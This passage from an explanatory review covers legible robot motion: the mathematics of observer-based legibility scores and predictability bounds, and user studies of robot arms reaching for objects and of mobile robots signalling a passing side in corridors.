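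For a sharper observer, with λ = 0.25, we divide all the costs by 0.25. P(B) is about 0.65 on the straight path and 0.92 on the bent one. The same 7% detour leaves one observer unsure and makes the other nearly certain, and the robot can't tell which one is watching. The choice of units has a similar effect. If engineers measured in centimetres and left λ at 1, every cost would be ten times as large and the imagined observer ten times as sharp.

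### Scoring a whole path and improving it

Those probabilities describe single moments. To score a whole trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal G* over time and give early moments more weight:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion, so the weight falls steadily to zero at the end. The score lies between 0 and 1, and is high when the observer gives the right goal a high probability from early on. With this weight and a hand moving at constant speed, the straight path to cup B scores about 0.58 and the bent one 0.63. For the sharper observer, the scores are 0.72 and 0.83. Dragan and Srinivasa got a similarly small difference in legibility between two reaches by HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. The more direct reach scored 0.63 for legibility and 0.54 for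 predictability, and the bent one scored 0.67 and 0.42.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a robot can raise the probability of its true goal. It can move more as people would expect for that goal, or less as they would expect for the others. The straight path already does the first perfectly. The bent path does the first slightly less well, since at (1, 1) it implies a detour of 0.29 to cup B, but it does the second by implying a larger detour, 0.90, to cup A.

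(A robot that wants to hide its goal can use the same mathematics. Yammanuru and colleagues score illegibility as 1 minus legibility, and their planner looks for paths that inform some observers while misleading others.)

To find a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, use gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the aim of raising a score. The robot starts with the most predictable trajectory and represents it as a row of points. For each point it calculates which way to move it to raise the score fastest. With two goals, this push is proportional to

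f(t) × P(A) × P(B) × (gradient of V_A − gradient of V_B)

where each gradient is the direction in which the remaining cost to that cup rises fastest. The bracket therefore points away from A and toward B. At (0.25, 1) on the straight path it is (0.63, 0.05), almost exactly sideways. P(A) × P(B) is largest when both are one half, so for a given bracket the push is strongest where the observer is most in doubt. The robot moves all the points a little, spreads each change over the neighbouring points to keep the path smooth, and repeats.

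After enough rounds the hand swings out to the right before it comes in to the cup. Animators have long used exaggeration like this to show what a character is about to do. The robot's exaggeration came out of the optimisation, without Dragan and Srinivasa programming it in.

How far the hand swings depends on the scene. If the cups are closer together, or the reach is shorter, the path bends more. If the robot is reaching for the middle cup of three in a row, the straight path is best, because leaning either way would suggest one of the outer cups. If there is an obstacle on the table, the robot may pass closer to it than people expect in order to make its goal clear. The search can settle on a path that is only locally best, so a different starting trajectory may produce a different path.

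The method is fast when a formula for V_G exists, as it does for the squared-speed cost. This let Dragan and Srinivasa optimise the motion of a whole arm in real time. With obstacles there is usually no formula, so the robot has to approximate V_G for every goal. A crude approximation may be enough, since it only has to lead to a legible path.

Planning a complete path in advance is also awkward when a person keeps changing what the robot should do, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores one action at a time. The score is the logarithm of the action's likelihood under the goal the robot has inferred for its user, minus the same quantity for the goal most easily confused with it. A negative score means that the action looks more like a move toward the other goal. Goyal and colleagues instead plan three seconds ahead for a robot in a hallway. Twenty times a second, their controller compares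 250 possible trajectories, adding a legibility term to the usual costs for safety and efficiency.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Gradient ascent on this score has a strange flaw, which is easiest to see with the squared-speed cost. If the rest of the motion takes one unit of time, V_G(Q) is half the squared distance from Q to the goal. For a hand at (x, y), the difference between the two cups is

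V_A − V_B = ½[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] = 2x

The forward distance y no longer appears. With λ = 1, P(B) is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.998 at x = 3. This probability keeps rising as the hand moves right but never reaches 1, and the gradient never becomes zero. Given enough rounds, the planner would send the hand off the table and out of the room. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this happens with two goals and this cost.

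Nothing in the score limits how far the hand can swing to the right, because the cost of the motion so far cancels out. Swinging half a metre to the right is a terrible way to reach cup B, but it is an even worse way to reach cup A. The modelled observer considers only those two goals, so it still infers that the robot is reaching for B.

Path length penalizes detours less. The hand's distance from A can exceed its distance from B by at most 2, the distance between the cups, so with λ = 1, P(B) cannot exceed 0.88 even when the hand is on cup B. A wider swing still raises P(B), but by smaller and smaller amounts.

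Real people can also suppose that the robot is broken or doing something else entirely. To add this third explanation to the example, we use the sharper observer, with λ = 0.25, and give each cup a weight of exp(−detour / λ), so a perfectly efficient motion toward a cup gives it a weight of 1. We then give "neither cup" a fixed weight of 0.05 and compare three paths when the hand is one unit forward.

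| Path to B goes through | Total length | P(B) with only two cups | P(B) if "neither" is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), straight | 4.12 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| (1, 1) | 4.41 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| (2, 1) | 5.40 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

In the original model, the widest path is the clearest, but it becomes by far the least clear once the observer can doubt that the robot wants either cup. The 0.05 is made up, but any fixed weight gives the same pattern, because a long enough detour brings the weight of B below that value.

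Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a predictability bound, a limit β on how costly the trajectory may be in the observer's eyes:

C ≤ β

This limit is called a "trust region", a term from optimisation that doesn't refer to people's trust in robots. While the trajectory's cost C is below β, the planner keeps raising the legibility score as before. When a step would push C past β, the planner removes the part of the step that raises C, keeps the rest, and corrects any small overshoot. The path can still change shape, for example by bending earlier, but it can't become more surprising overall.

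In the example, β = 4.5 allows the path through (1, 1) and rules out the one through (2, 1). If the whole path is at most 4.5 long, the detour to B can't exceed 4.5 − 4.12 = 0.38 at any point, so the weight of B never falls below 0.22, which is more than four times the weight of "neither". Dragan's thesis similarly explains the bound as an approximate way to keep the "something else" explanation from becoming too likely.

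The bound keeps the robot away from motions for which the model fails, but it doesn't change the model. Somebody also has to choose β. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning it from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is. It takes experiments to find out whether real observers become confused at roughly the point where such a limit would stop the robot.

### What the model takes for granted

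The robot has to know C, and the observer has to assume the same C. Pagliarani and colleagues call this assumption "convenient but restrictive", since people can rarely state their expectations as a cost and may not think like the robot's planner at all. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for a bottle, they got five different answers. A wrong C can make the bend useless. For example, if an observer believes the robot's elbow forces it to swing right whatever it is reaching for, a swing to the right is no evidence that it is reaching for the right-hand cup.

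One response is to learn the expectations from people. *SLOT-V* (2022) criticizes earlier work for building observer models by hand, and trains one instead. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, estimates what people value in a robot's behaviour from when and how they correct it. A method can learn the components of the score and keep the score itself, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses the time-weighted average.

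The robot also needs to consider the same goals as the observer. Suppose there is a third cup at (3, 4) that the planner has left out, perhaps because the robot would never need it. The sharper observer doesn't know this and sees the hand at (1, 1), almost exactly on the way to the third cup. P(B) is then only 0.25, and the third cup gets 0.73. On the straight path, the hand would have been at (0.25, 1), and B would still have been the most likely goal, with 0.45. The bend that helped with two cups now makes the wrong cup look most likely. The predictability bound doesn't prevent this, because the path's length hasn't changed.

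Early legibility planners assumed that the observer pays attention and sees the whole motion. Yammanuru and colleagues drop the assumption of full visibility and score only the part of the path that each observer can see. *Legibot* (2024) similarly ignores stretches outside a person's field of view, and adds a term to its objective that encourages the robot to stay within it. Goyal and colleagues represent distraction with a larger λ. In the example with λ = 1, P(B) cannot exceed 0.88 on any path, so it never reaches the 0.92 that the sharper observer reached at (1, 1).

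A larger λ represents only one kind of inattention, in which the observer is equally less sure about everything. Someone who looks up from a phone halfway through the reach may have completely missed the early part, which is weighted most heavily. A later bend might be better for this person.

Finally, the goal has to stay the same throughout. If somebody takes cup B while the hand is at (1, 1), the robot has to go to A instead. The hand is now 3.61 away from A, compared with 3.25 if it had taken the straight path, and the sharper observer gives A a probability of only 0.08, so the person expects the robot to go somewhere else. Because pedestrians often change course, two of Goyal and colleagues' controllers let the robot change its intended passing side as the person moves.

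## Does legible motion help people who work beside a robot?

The first people to judge legible motion saw it only on video. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The videos showed a dot on a screen, the robot HERB and a human each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each made a predictable reach, which went roughly straight to the object, and a legible one, which swung out to the right first.

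Some of the recruits watched a video of one of these reaches and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible reaches and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while guessing at a random moment would have averaged 2.5. People recognised the goal earlier from legible motion, and the difference was statistically significant but small. The type of motion accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02).

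The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB, and weaker for the human. People who watched the human's bent reach were usually right, but they took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that we hesitate at even slightly odd human movement because we have firm expectations of how people move. If so, humanoid robots might have less room to exaggerate their movements than robots that don't look human.

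Dragan and Srinivasa wanted only the path of the hand to differ, so they slowed the videos down and cropped out the human's head to hide the eyes. They also gave HERB the same timing, elbow position and finger movements in both versions. This makes the comparison better controlled but less like working beside a robot, where the arm moves at full speed and the person has a task besides watching for the arm's goal.

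### Five expectations of one robot

Other recruits learned the goal in advance. They imagined how the character would reach for the object, drew the path, then watched both versions and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined. The predictable reach scored 0.8 higher on average, but people found HERB's bent, legible reach at least as expected as its straight, predictable one. They drew the dot and the human going straight to the object, but drew HERB's path sometimes straight and sometimes much like the legible one.

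Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without a technical background to explain what they expected HERB to do. Two thought its hand would come in from the right because of the other object. One reasoned that the hand was big enough to knock the object over, and the other that a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB was too stiff for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time, along two straight lines. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The fifth thought it would push against the other object to help get a grip.

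All five people were working out a sensible way for HERB to reach the bottle, broadly in line with the principle of rational action, but they had different ideas of what its body could do. Five interviews can't show how widely expectations vary in general, though the drawings from the larger group also suggest that they vary. This variation is a serious problem for a planner that uses a single cost function for everybody, and Dragan and Srinivasa blame it for the small effects in their experiment.

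The robot could learn each person's expectations from demonstrations, or people could get used to the robot. In early results from Dragan and Srinivasa, seeing more of the robot's motion helped people anticipate it when the robot was minimizing squared speed, as in the straight reach, but helped much less when its cost function was less natural. Dragan and Srinivasa think a robot will probably need both approaches.

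### How much exaggeration is too much

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven versions of the dot's path to see where the predictability bound, β, should lie. One was the most predictable path, and the others had bounds of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person saw one version in a slow, 28-second video. Across 297 usable responses, every path with a bound of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the score peaked at β = 40. The choice of bound accounted for about 20% of the variation, a much larger effect than in the first experiment.

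The researchers had expected legibility to fall again beyond the peak, but it didn't fall significantly. The average combined two different responses. When the path swung very wide, most people stopped the video almost at once, while others waited until the end, when the dot had nearly arrived and the goal was obvious anyway. The score therefore provided little information about what people thought in between.

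Dragan and Srinivasa showed the first half of a path to another 90 people and asked them to name the goal and say how sure they were. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than on either the most predictable path or the widest one, with confidence in a wrong answer counted as negative. The widest path exaggerated too much, and people who saw it were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object, a possibility that the planner's model of the observer leaves out.

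The number 40 applies only to this experiment, because it depends on the scene and on the units of the cost function. The participants were also watching a dot on a screen. A person standing next to a heavy arm might become uneasy at a much smaller swing than the one that puzzled these viewers.

### Making tea with a robot

In 2015 Dragan and colleagues tested the three kinds of motion on eighteen people who filled tea orders with a real two-armed robot. Only five of them had a technical background. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour from matching bins. People who could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for could start collecting sooner.

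After a practice round with predictable motion, each person did the task three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion. Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so people had to work out its goal only for the first and third orders. The third order was the harder test because the back cups were close together, while the front ones were far apart.

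Dragan and colleagues measured coordination time, the time from the start of the robot's motion until the person correctly inferred its goal. On the third order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. On the first order, legible motion made no difference, as the theory predicts, because a straight reach for one of two well-separated cups already makes the goal clear.

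However, people did not finish the whole order significantly sooner (p = .27). The video recordings suggest this was because some people who had picked the right cup early looked back at the robot to make sure while gathering the ingredients, and lost part of the time they had gained. Perhaps they would stop checking after a week with the robot. But checking may be sensible, and people who had to pay for spoiled orders might do it even more. Fifteen of the 18 people did finish sooner with legible motion, so there may also have been a modest gain that the group was too small to establish.

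Another feature of the design favours legible motion. All the robot's reaches took the same time, even though a bent path is longer than a straight one. This was a fair way to isolate the effect on coordination, but it meant that the robot had to move its hand faster along the bent path, which a robot already working at its speed limit couldn't do.

The biggest differences were between functional motion and the other two. With functional motion, people took much longer to work out which cup the robot was reaching for and to finish the order. One person, hurrying to catch up, called out "Wait for me!" Another felt that the robot had tricked them, and some thought it was searching for a cup. But Dragan and colleagues had generated several functional paths for each reach and deliberately used the least legible, so their result probably overstates how much trouble functional motion usually causes.

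Surprisingly, few people seemed afraid of the erratic arm. Some leaned back or carried their ingredients around it, but most kept working while it moved and complained only that it was hard to coordinate with. Dragan and colleagues wonder whether being in a laboratory led people to overtrust the robot, relying on it more than its abilities justified. If so, we can't learn much from the experiment about how safe people would feel elsewhere.

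Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible version. Participants also tended to rate it slightly higher than the predictable version on qualities such as fluency and trust, but these differences weren't significant. Safety ratings were the same for both.

### Why the helpful motion seemed the expected one

The same people also rated how well each motion had matched their expectations. The legible motion scored slightly higher, although the predictable motion should have, especially since they had practised with it. Some people called the legible motion direct or efficient. Some called the straight reach inefficient, or wrongly said that it had gone toward the other cup first.

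Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. They think people found one motion easier to work with and then concluded that they would have expected it all along. They cite a correlation of .91 between people's ratings of how predictable and how legible a motion was. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure covers all three kinds of motion and people rated functional motion badly on both scales, which alone would produce a high correlation. The more important finding is that people did not rate the straight reach as more predictable.

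Another possible explanation is that some of the tea makers really did expect the robot to swing out. In the video experiment, people who had no shared task to influence them had found HERB's bent reach at least as expected as its straight one. To check, Dragan and colleagues ran an online follow-up with 16 people, who saw a reach from the practice round, thought about how the robot would move in the test situation, and then chose between videos of the two motions. They had nothing to coordinate, and they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.

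This supports rationalisation, but not very strongly. The reported p-value (.0251) matches 22 out of 32 choices, so each person apparently chose twice, and two choices from one person are weaker evidence than one choice each from two people. The follow-up also replaced a real robot with a video, so the shared task wasn't the only difference. Still, workers asked whether a robot moves predictably may answer based on how easy it is to work with.

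### Attempts to find the benefit again

The closest thing to an independent replication is an experiment by Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018), *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which 18 students worked with a real robot to empty cups. The robot carried its cup to one of two bins, and each student had to pour into the same bin. The researchers compared legible with predictable motion and varied how early the robot recognised which cup the student was taking.

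Legible motion had only a marginally significant effect on how soon the students set off toward a bin. The time from then until they began to pour did not differ significantly. The students nevertheless rated the team as more fluent and the robot as more capable when it moved legibly. Fourteen of them thought one of the four versions was clearly the best, and about 11 of those chose a version with legible motion. With only 18 people in each experiment, this result and the one from the tea orders are both compatible with a real time saving of rather less than a third.

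A larger experiment found no benefit from legible motion when people supervised a robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it to the right place when it was about to make a mistake. The arm moved predictably, legibly or in a deliberately misleading way, starting toward holes other than its target. The type of motion did not significantly change how accurately people predicted the arm's mistakes, and there was no sign that legible motion made them step in sooner.

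Legible motion may have shown no effect here partly because people corrected the arm so late. With both predictable and legible motion, the arm had on average covered between 84% and 96% of its path before they corrected it, and by then almost any motion makes the arm's goal clear. The tea makers, by contrast, had a reason to act on what they saw early in the reach. Wang and colleagues also note that they had only ten people for each combination of motion and robot skill, so they could easily have missed an effect.

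In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) used virtual reality to study how early a person needs information from a robot's movement. People used a hand-held tool to take a small peg from a simulated robot arm, and had to line the tool up with the peg. The arm moved forward for 1.2 seconds and then held the peg in place for about half a second. It turned the peg to its final angle before moving forward, during the first or second half of the movement, or gradually throughout.

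When the arm turned the peg in the second half, people took longer to reach it than in any other condition. They also missed it more often than when the arm had turned it beforehand or turned it throughout. There were no such differences among the earlier timings. People may need the information before they commit to a movement, and may gain little from getting it even earlier. The usual legibility score gives the most weight to the earliest moments, so it may reward a robot for revealing its goal before its partner can use that information.

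In another of Keenan and Dessing's experiments, people set off sooner and reached more directly when the arm moved first than when it waited for them. But they did about as well when the arm waited and then steered toward wherever they were reaching. So a robot that adapts well can make up for some of the information it doesn't give. However, people always tried this version last, when they had the most practice, and Keenan and Dessing describe the whole study as exploratory. The peg was also virtual and had no weight, so people had to rely on their eyes more than they would in a real handover.

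### Crowded tables and shared control

All the reaches described so far had very few possible goals. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 40 people watch two-armed Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 crowded together. The robot paused during each reach so that people could rank their guesses. Their guesses were much further from the right object in the crowded scene. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since 20 objects allow more wrong guesses than five.

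Two legible motion planners did equally well on the tidy table. On the crowded one, the planner that steered the hand away from unwanted objects did clearly better than the other, an established method. A test with five objects would have given no reason to prefer the planner that avoided unwanted objects. Neither planner made a plain straight reach, so we can't tell from the experiment whether exaggeration helps on a crowded table. Many participants said they wanted smoother motion or straight lines, and Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues got no consistent answer about how the robot should move.

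The clearest recent gains come from shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm while the robot infers the target and helps. Legible motion shows the person which object the robot has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 20 people first steered a dot toward one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Halfway there, they could name the target the robot had inferred in 54% of trials with ordinary help, barely above chance, and in 96% with moderately legible help.

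Fifteen people then did a similar task with a real arm and two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible help reduced their steering effort by 27%, presumably because they could see that the robot had identified their goal and let it carry on. The reach took 12% longer, about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The tea experiment could not show this delay because the motions it compared had equal durations. People who find steering tiring may accept the delay more readily than people waiting for the arm to finish.

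More legibility wasn't always better. In the on-screen test, the strongest setting raised the share of correct answers to 99%, but people didn't rate the collaboration higher than with the moderate setting, and some found the robot too assertive. The experiments didn't examine what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. A very legible movement would at least make the mistake obvious, but the person might have to fight the arm to correct it.

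*But Where Are You Going?*, which brings together studies of people who work around mobile robots, notes that most research on robot motion takes place in laboratories. This is true of the experiments with arms, in which people spent at most one session with the robot, on a task designed to make the robot's goal matter. A worker who spends months beside the same arm may learn to notice small differences that a newcomer misses, and Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues suggest that a trained partner may mainly need the robot to be consistent.

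Under the observer model, practice could help someone recognise a robot's goal from less exaggerated motion. If so, legible motion may help most in the first days with a robot. A company could test this by timing the same workers again after a few months.

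## What do people need to anticipate when they pass a robot?

A worker at a bench can stand still and watch a robot arm, but someone walking toward a robot in a corridor reaches it within a few seconds, and every step they take changes what the robot should do. The pedestrian mainly needs to know which side to pass on, whereas the people filling tea orders had to work out where the robot's hand would end up.

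People mostly settle which side to pass on and who gives way without speaking. *But Where Are You Going?* describes a shift that one of its researchers spent moving carts in an Amazon warehouse, where the main walkways were 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide and a cart nearly filled most of them. Workers agreed on a side by making eye contact and seeing where there was room between the pallets. The side became clear about three metres ahead in the most cluttered places and up to 15 metres ahead in open ones. Whoever could move more easily gave way. A worker with empty hands stepped aside for someone with a load, and someone with a loaded pallet jack made way for a cart, which is harder to steer.

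Robots mostly can't make eye contact, so they have to signal more through their motion. Motion has passing-side legibility if it shows a person early which side the robot will pass on. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) extends the usual definitions of legibility and predictability to cover this by replacing the fixed goal with a region that can move during the encounter. Under these definitions, legible motion lets people quickly infer how the robot will avoid them, and predictable motion lets them carry on with confidence.

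### How Social Momentum signals a side

Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper proposed a way to compute such motion in *Social Momentum* (2018). The robot uses how people have been moving to estimate how each of them is likely to avoid the others, then moves in a way that confirms what they expect. It expresses a passing side as a number using angular momentum, the physical measure of how strongly objects are turning about a point.

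Two people who pass in a corridor turn slightly about the midpoint between them. Seen from above, they turn anticlockwise if both keep to their right and clockwise if both keep to their left. If we give a robot and a person the same mass, one unit each, their angular momentum about the midpoint is

L = ½ (Δx · Δv_y − Δy · Δv_x)

where Δx and Δy are the robot's position minus the person's, and Δv_x and Δv_y are the robot's velocity minus the person's. The sign of L gives the passing side, and its size shows how clear the side is.

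Suppose a robot and a person are four metres apart and heading straight for each other. L is zero because their motion favours neither side. If the robot starts drifting to its right at 0.1 metres per second, L becomes 0.2. If the person also drifts to their own right at that speed, L doubles to 0.4. If the person instead drifts to their own left at that speed, both are heading for the same wall and L falls back to zero, which is how the "reciprocal dance" begins.

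The robot's planner rewards motion that increases the magnitude of L without changing its sign, so the robot reinforces whichever side is emerging. This is less useful when no side is emerging. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues address that case in *Proactive Opinion Driven Robot Navigation Around Human Movers* (2024). Even if neither the person nor the surroundings give their robot a reason to prefer either side, it quickly commits to one when it has to avoid someone, so the person at least has something to respond to.

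In simulations, Social Momentum produced less tangled paths than common methods of collision avoidance. A user study suggested that observers find less tangled paths easier to read. Because the study tested observers, it takes an experiment with real encounters to find out whether such paths help pedestrians.

### Five controllers in one corridor

Goyal and colleagues ran such an experiment in a laboratory corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers. They asked 45 people to play factory inspectors who put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A Stretch 2, a slim wheeled robot, always travelled in the opposite direction. In each trial, which lasted about 80 seconds, the participant walked the corridor six times, setting off at the sound of a gong so that they kept meeting the robot head-on.

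Everyone did five trials, one with each of five controllers. These shared the same basic planner and differed in what the robot's motion was supposed to make clear:

- The destination controller rewarded motion that showed which end of the corridor the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller picked left or right at random before the trial and steered toward an artificial goal on that side.
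- The adaptive-side controller used the person's movement to work out which side they were likely to take, and chose the other.
- Social Momentum reinforced the side that was already emerging.
- The last controller had no legibility term and planned only for safety and efficiency.

The timings below show how long before their closest approach the person and robot got on course to pass at a comfortable distance and stayed on course from then on.

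| Controller | Safe side settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot moved at up to 0.33, so they approached each other at up to about 1.4 metres per second. When the robot used Social Momentum, the two had settled on a safe side for passing while they were still more than two metres apart, compared with about 40 centimetres, when they were almost level, without a legibility term.

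The controller designed to make the robot's destination legible did no better than the one with no legibility term. It sent the robot straight down the middle, where the other person was also walking. People complained that this robot "ignored my location" and that they felt about to bump into it every time. They rated it significantly less competent than Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller, but not reliably less competent than the robot with no legibility term. They also changed speed most abruptly around it. People walked more smoothly with all three controllers that signalled a side than with the one that had no legibility term.

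People's own ratings don't fit so well with this. After each trial they rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their answers didn't differ significantly between controllers. This may be because the statement is about where the robot was going, and everybody knew it was going to the other end. Still, nobody has shown directly that these people read the robot's intent sooner. Goyal and colleagues worked out the timings and the robot's share of the avoiding afterwards, as an exploratory analysis, partly because the ratings had shown no significant difference.

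The way the timings are defined also favours Social Momentum. If two walkers keep their current velocities, L is half their relative speed multiplied by the distance at which they will pass each other. A planner that rewards a larger L therefore rewards nearly the same thing the timings measure. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers don't use angular momentum and still did much better than the remaining two.

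### Showing a side or getting out of the way

A robot that moves to the right shows where it will pass, but it also leaves more space on the left, and a pedestrian could walk into that space without inferring anything. The adaptive-side controller makes the effect of legibility even harder to isolate because it chooses the side the person is less likely to want. That choice is polite, so the controller's good ratings may have little to do with legibility.

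The best evidence that signalling helps comes from the fixed-side controller, which chose its side without regard to the person. People still settled on a safe side almost a second earlier than they did with no legibility term. The robot was not just following local custom, since only about half of the encounters with this controller ended with the two passing on the customary side, compared with 76% with no legibility term, 81% with the destination controller, and 69% across all encounters. The fixed-side controller coordinated better with people than those other two controllers did, even though it often took the unexpected side.

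This didn't make people like the robot more. They rated it as competent as the robot with no legibility term, and found it less comfortable than the adaptive-side robot. One person said that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". An early signal seems to make the encounter smoother, while adapting to people seems to improve their opinion of the robot.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, because the fixed-side robot also moved out of the middle and did more of the avoiding. Its side was also chosen before the trial began, so people may have learned it after a pass or two and stopped needing the signal. A better test would compare two robots that end up equally far to one side, one moving over early and the other late. On the other hand, even with Social Momentum the person did more than three quarters of the avoiding, so the robot wasn't simply getting out of their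 way.

A robot could also show which side it will pass on without any special manoeuvre. Amazon workers who acted out encounters with warehouse robots recommended that the robots stay off-centre in the aisles, so that a person could pass on whichever side they were already on. None of them suggested exaggerated movements. When they played the robot in a head-on encounter, they signalled like a car, with imaginary blinkers or a wave in the direction they would take. The workers were only imagining these encounters, and the researchers point out that workers might dislike some of the suggestions in practice. A robot that always keeps to one side of an aisle would be predictable and have passing-side legibility, at least where there's room.

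### Pedestrians who aren't paying attention

In the observer model, a distracted pedestrian has a larger λ and is less sure of every prediction. Suppose the robot can pass on either side, and its motion fits the side it will take better than the other by a cost difference of 1. An attentive person with λ = 0.5 is 88% sure of the right side, a less attentive one with λ = 1 is 73% sure, and a very distracted one with λ = 5 is 55% sure, which is close to guessing. To make the person with λ = 1 as sure as the attentive one, the robot has to double the cost difference. It must exaggerate its motion more for a more distracted pedestrian, and in a corridor two metres wide it soon runs out of space.

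According to this model, a given movement should help distracted people less. Goyal and colleagues expected the opposite. They thought distraction would make passing a robot harder, so even a subtle signal would help more.

They tested this with another 45 people, who walked up and down the same corridor while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The task distracted them. Participants reported about twice as much mental demand as the people in the first study and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. They met only Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the robot with no legibility term.

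Distraction didn't significantly change the effect of any controller on any measure, so the hypothesis failed. Distracted people settled on a safe side 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, compared with 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 with no legibility term. Social Momentum's advantage over no legibility term was therefore about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.35 among undistracted people. Distracted people also still walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no legibility term. The model's pessimistic prediction did no better than its optimistic one, although a comparison between two separate groups of 45 could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

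When people were distracted, their ratings of the three robots for competence and discomfort no longer differed much, even though legible motion still made their walk smoother. A company that relied on surveys of busy pedestrians would therefore conclude that legible motion was a waste of effort.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to motion at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what it means. People may instead just walk into the space the robot has left, which would need even less attention. The listening task can't separate these explanations. It also left people's eyes free much of the time, and someone absorbed in reading messages might miss the signal. The study didn't test λ itself, since the robot didn't adjust it to suit the person. A robot that did so would first have to judge how distracted somebody is, which Goyal and colleagues leave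 to later work.

All of these results come from a robot with a top speed of 0.33 metres per second, the manufacturer's recommended limit. That was less than a third of people's walking speed, so they could decide late without much risk. Amazon workers wanted robots to go at about 1.3 metres per second when nobody was near. At that speed, a robot approaching someone walking normally would have to show which side it will take while still almost four metres away to give them the same 1.63 seconds. Early signals might well matter more then, but they would also be harder to give. Social Momentum smoothed people's walking most among those who walked fast, which may be a sign that early signals matter more at higher speeds, but the statistical test for this pattern was not significant.

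The participants were also young, with average ages of 22 and 24, and fairly familiar with robots. In at least the first study, they came from a university. Unlike a healthy student, someone with a walking frame can't sidestep a slow robot at the last moment. We can't tell from either study whether that person would gain much more from an early signal or would stop and wait for any robot, whatever it does.

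### What the pedestrian can see

Moving sideways works well as a signal to someone walking toward the robot. If a robot four metres ahead moves 30 centimetres to the side, it shifts by about four degrees in an oncoming person's view, and the shift grows as they get closer. Someone about to cross the robot's path from the side would find the same movement much harder to notice, because it is mostly toward or away from them. *Point of View* similarly criticises the common practice of judging robot navigation from above, because a bird's-eye view doesn't capture what a pedestrian experiences.

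The planner in *Legibot* takes the observer's viewpoint into account. It estimates which way a person is facing, assumes they can see 60 degrees to either side, and changes the robot's path when they turn their head. The researchers tested it with 132 people, who watched videos of a simulated restaurant robot from the position of one of two customers and said which customer it was approaching. With the legible planner, more of them were right in each of the first two quarters of the robot's path. By the third quarter there was no significant difference, presumably because the robot's goal had become obvious.

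This shows that a robot can make its destination clearer to seated observers, but not how much planning for their viewpoints contributed, because the ordinary planner in the comparison had no legibility terms. The observers were also passive and had good reason to care about the destination, since customers want to know whether the food is coming to their table. *Legibot* cites earlier work in which paths tailored to one person made the goal easier for that person to infer but could make it harder for others.

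People cannot read a robot's motion when a wall hides it. Amazon workers worried about noticing robots too late when they came out of an aisle or round a corner, especially as a heavy cart takes time to stop. They wanted the robots to slow down or stop at blind corners, and some suggested a sound, or a beacon at the end of an aisle with a robot in it. Some also wanted the robot to turn its body as if looking both ways before it entered an intersection, but this motion would help only people who could already see the robot.

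### More than one person, and more than one route

Choosing a side to pass on is harder for a robot when several people are around. A robot that goes between two walkers passes one on its left and the other on its right, so moving away from one means moving closer to the other. The corridor studies did not test this, since each person met the robot alone.

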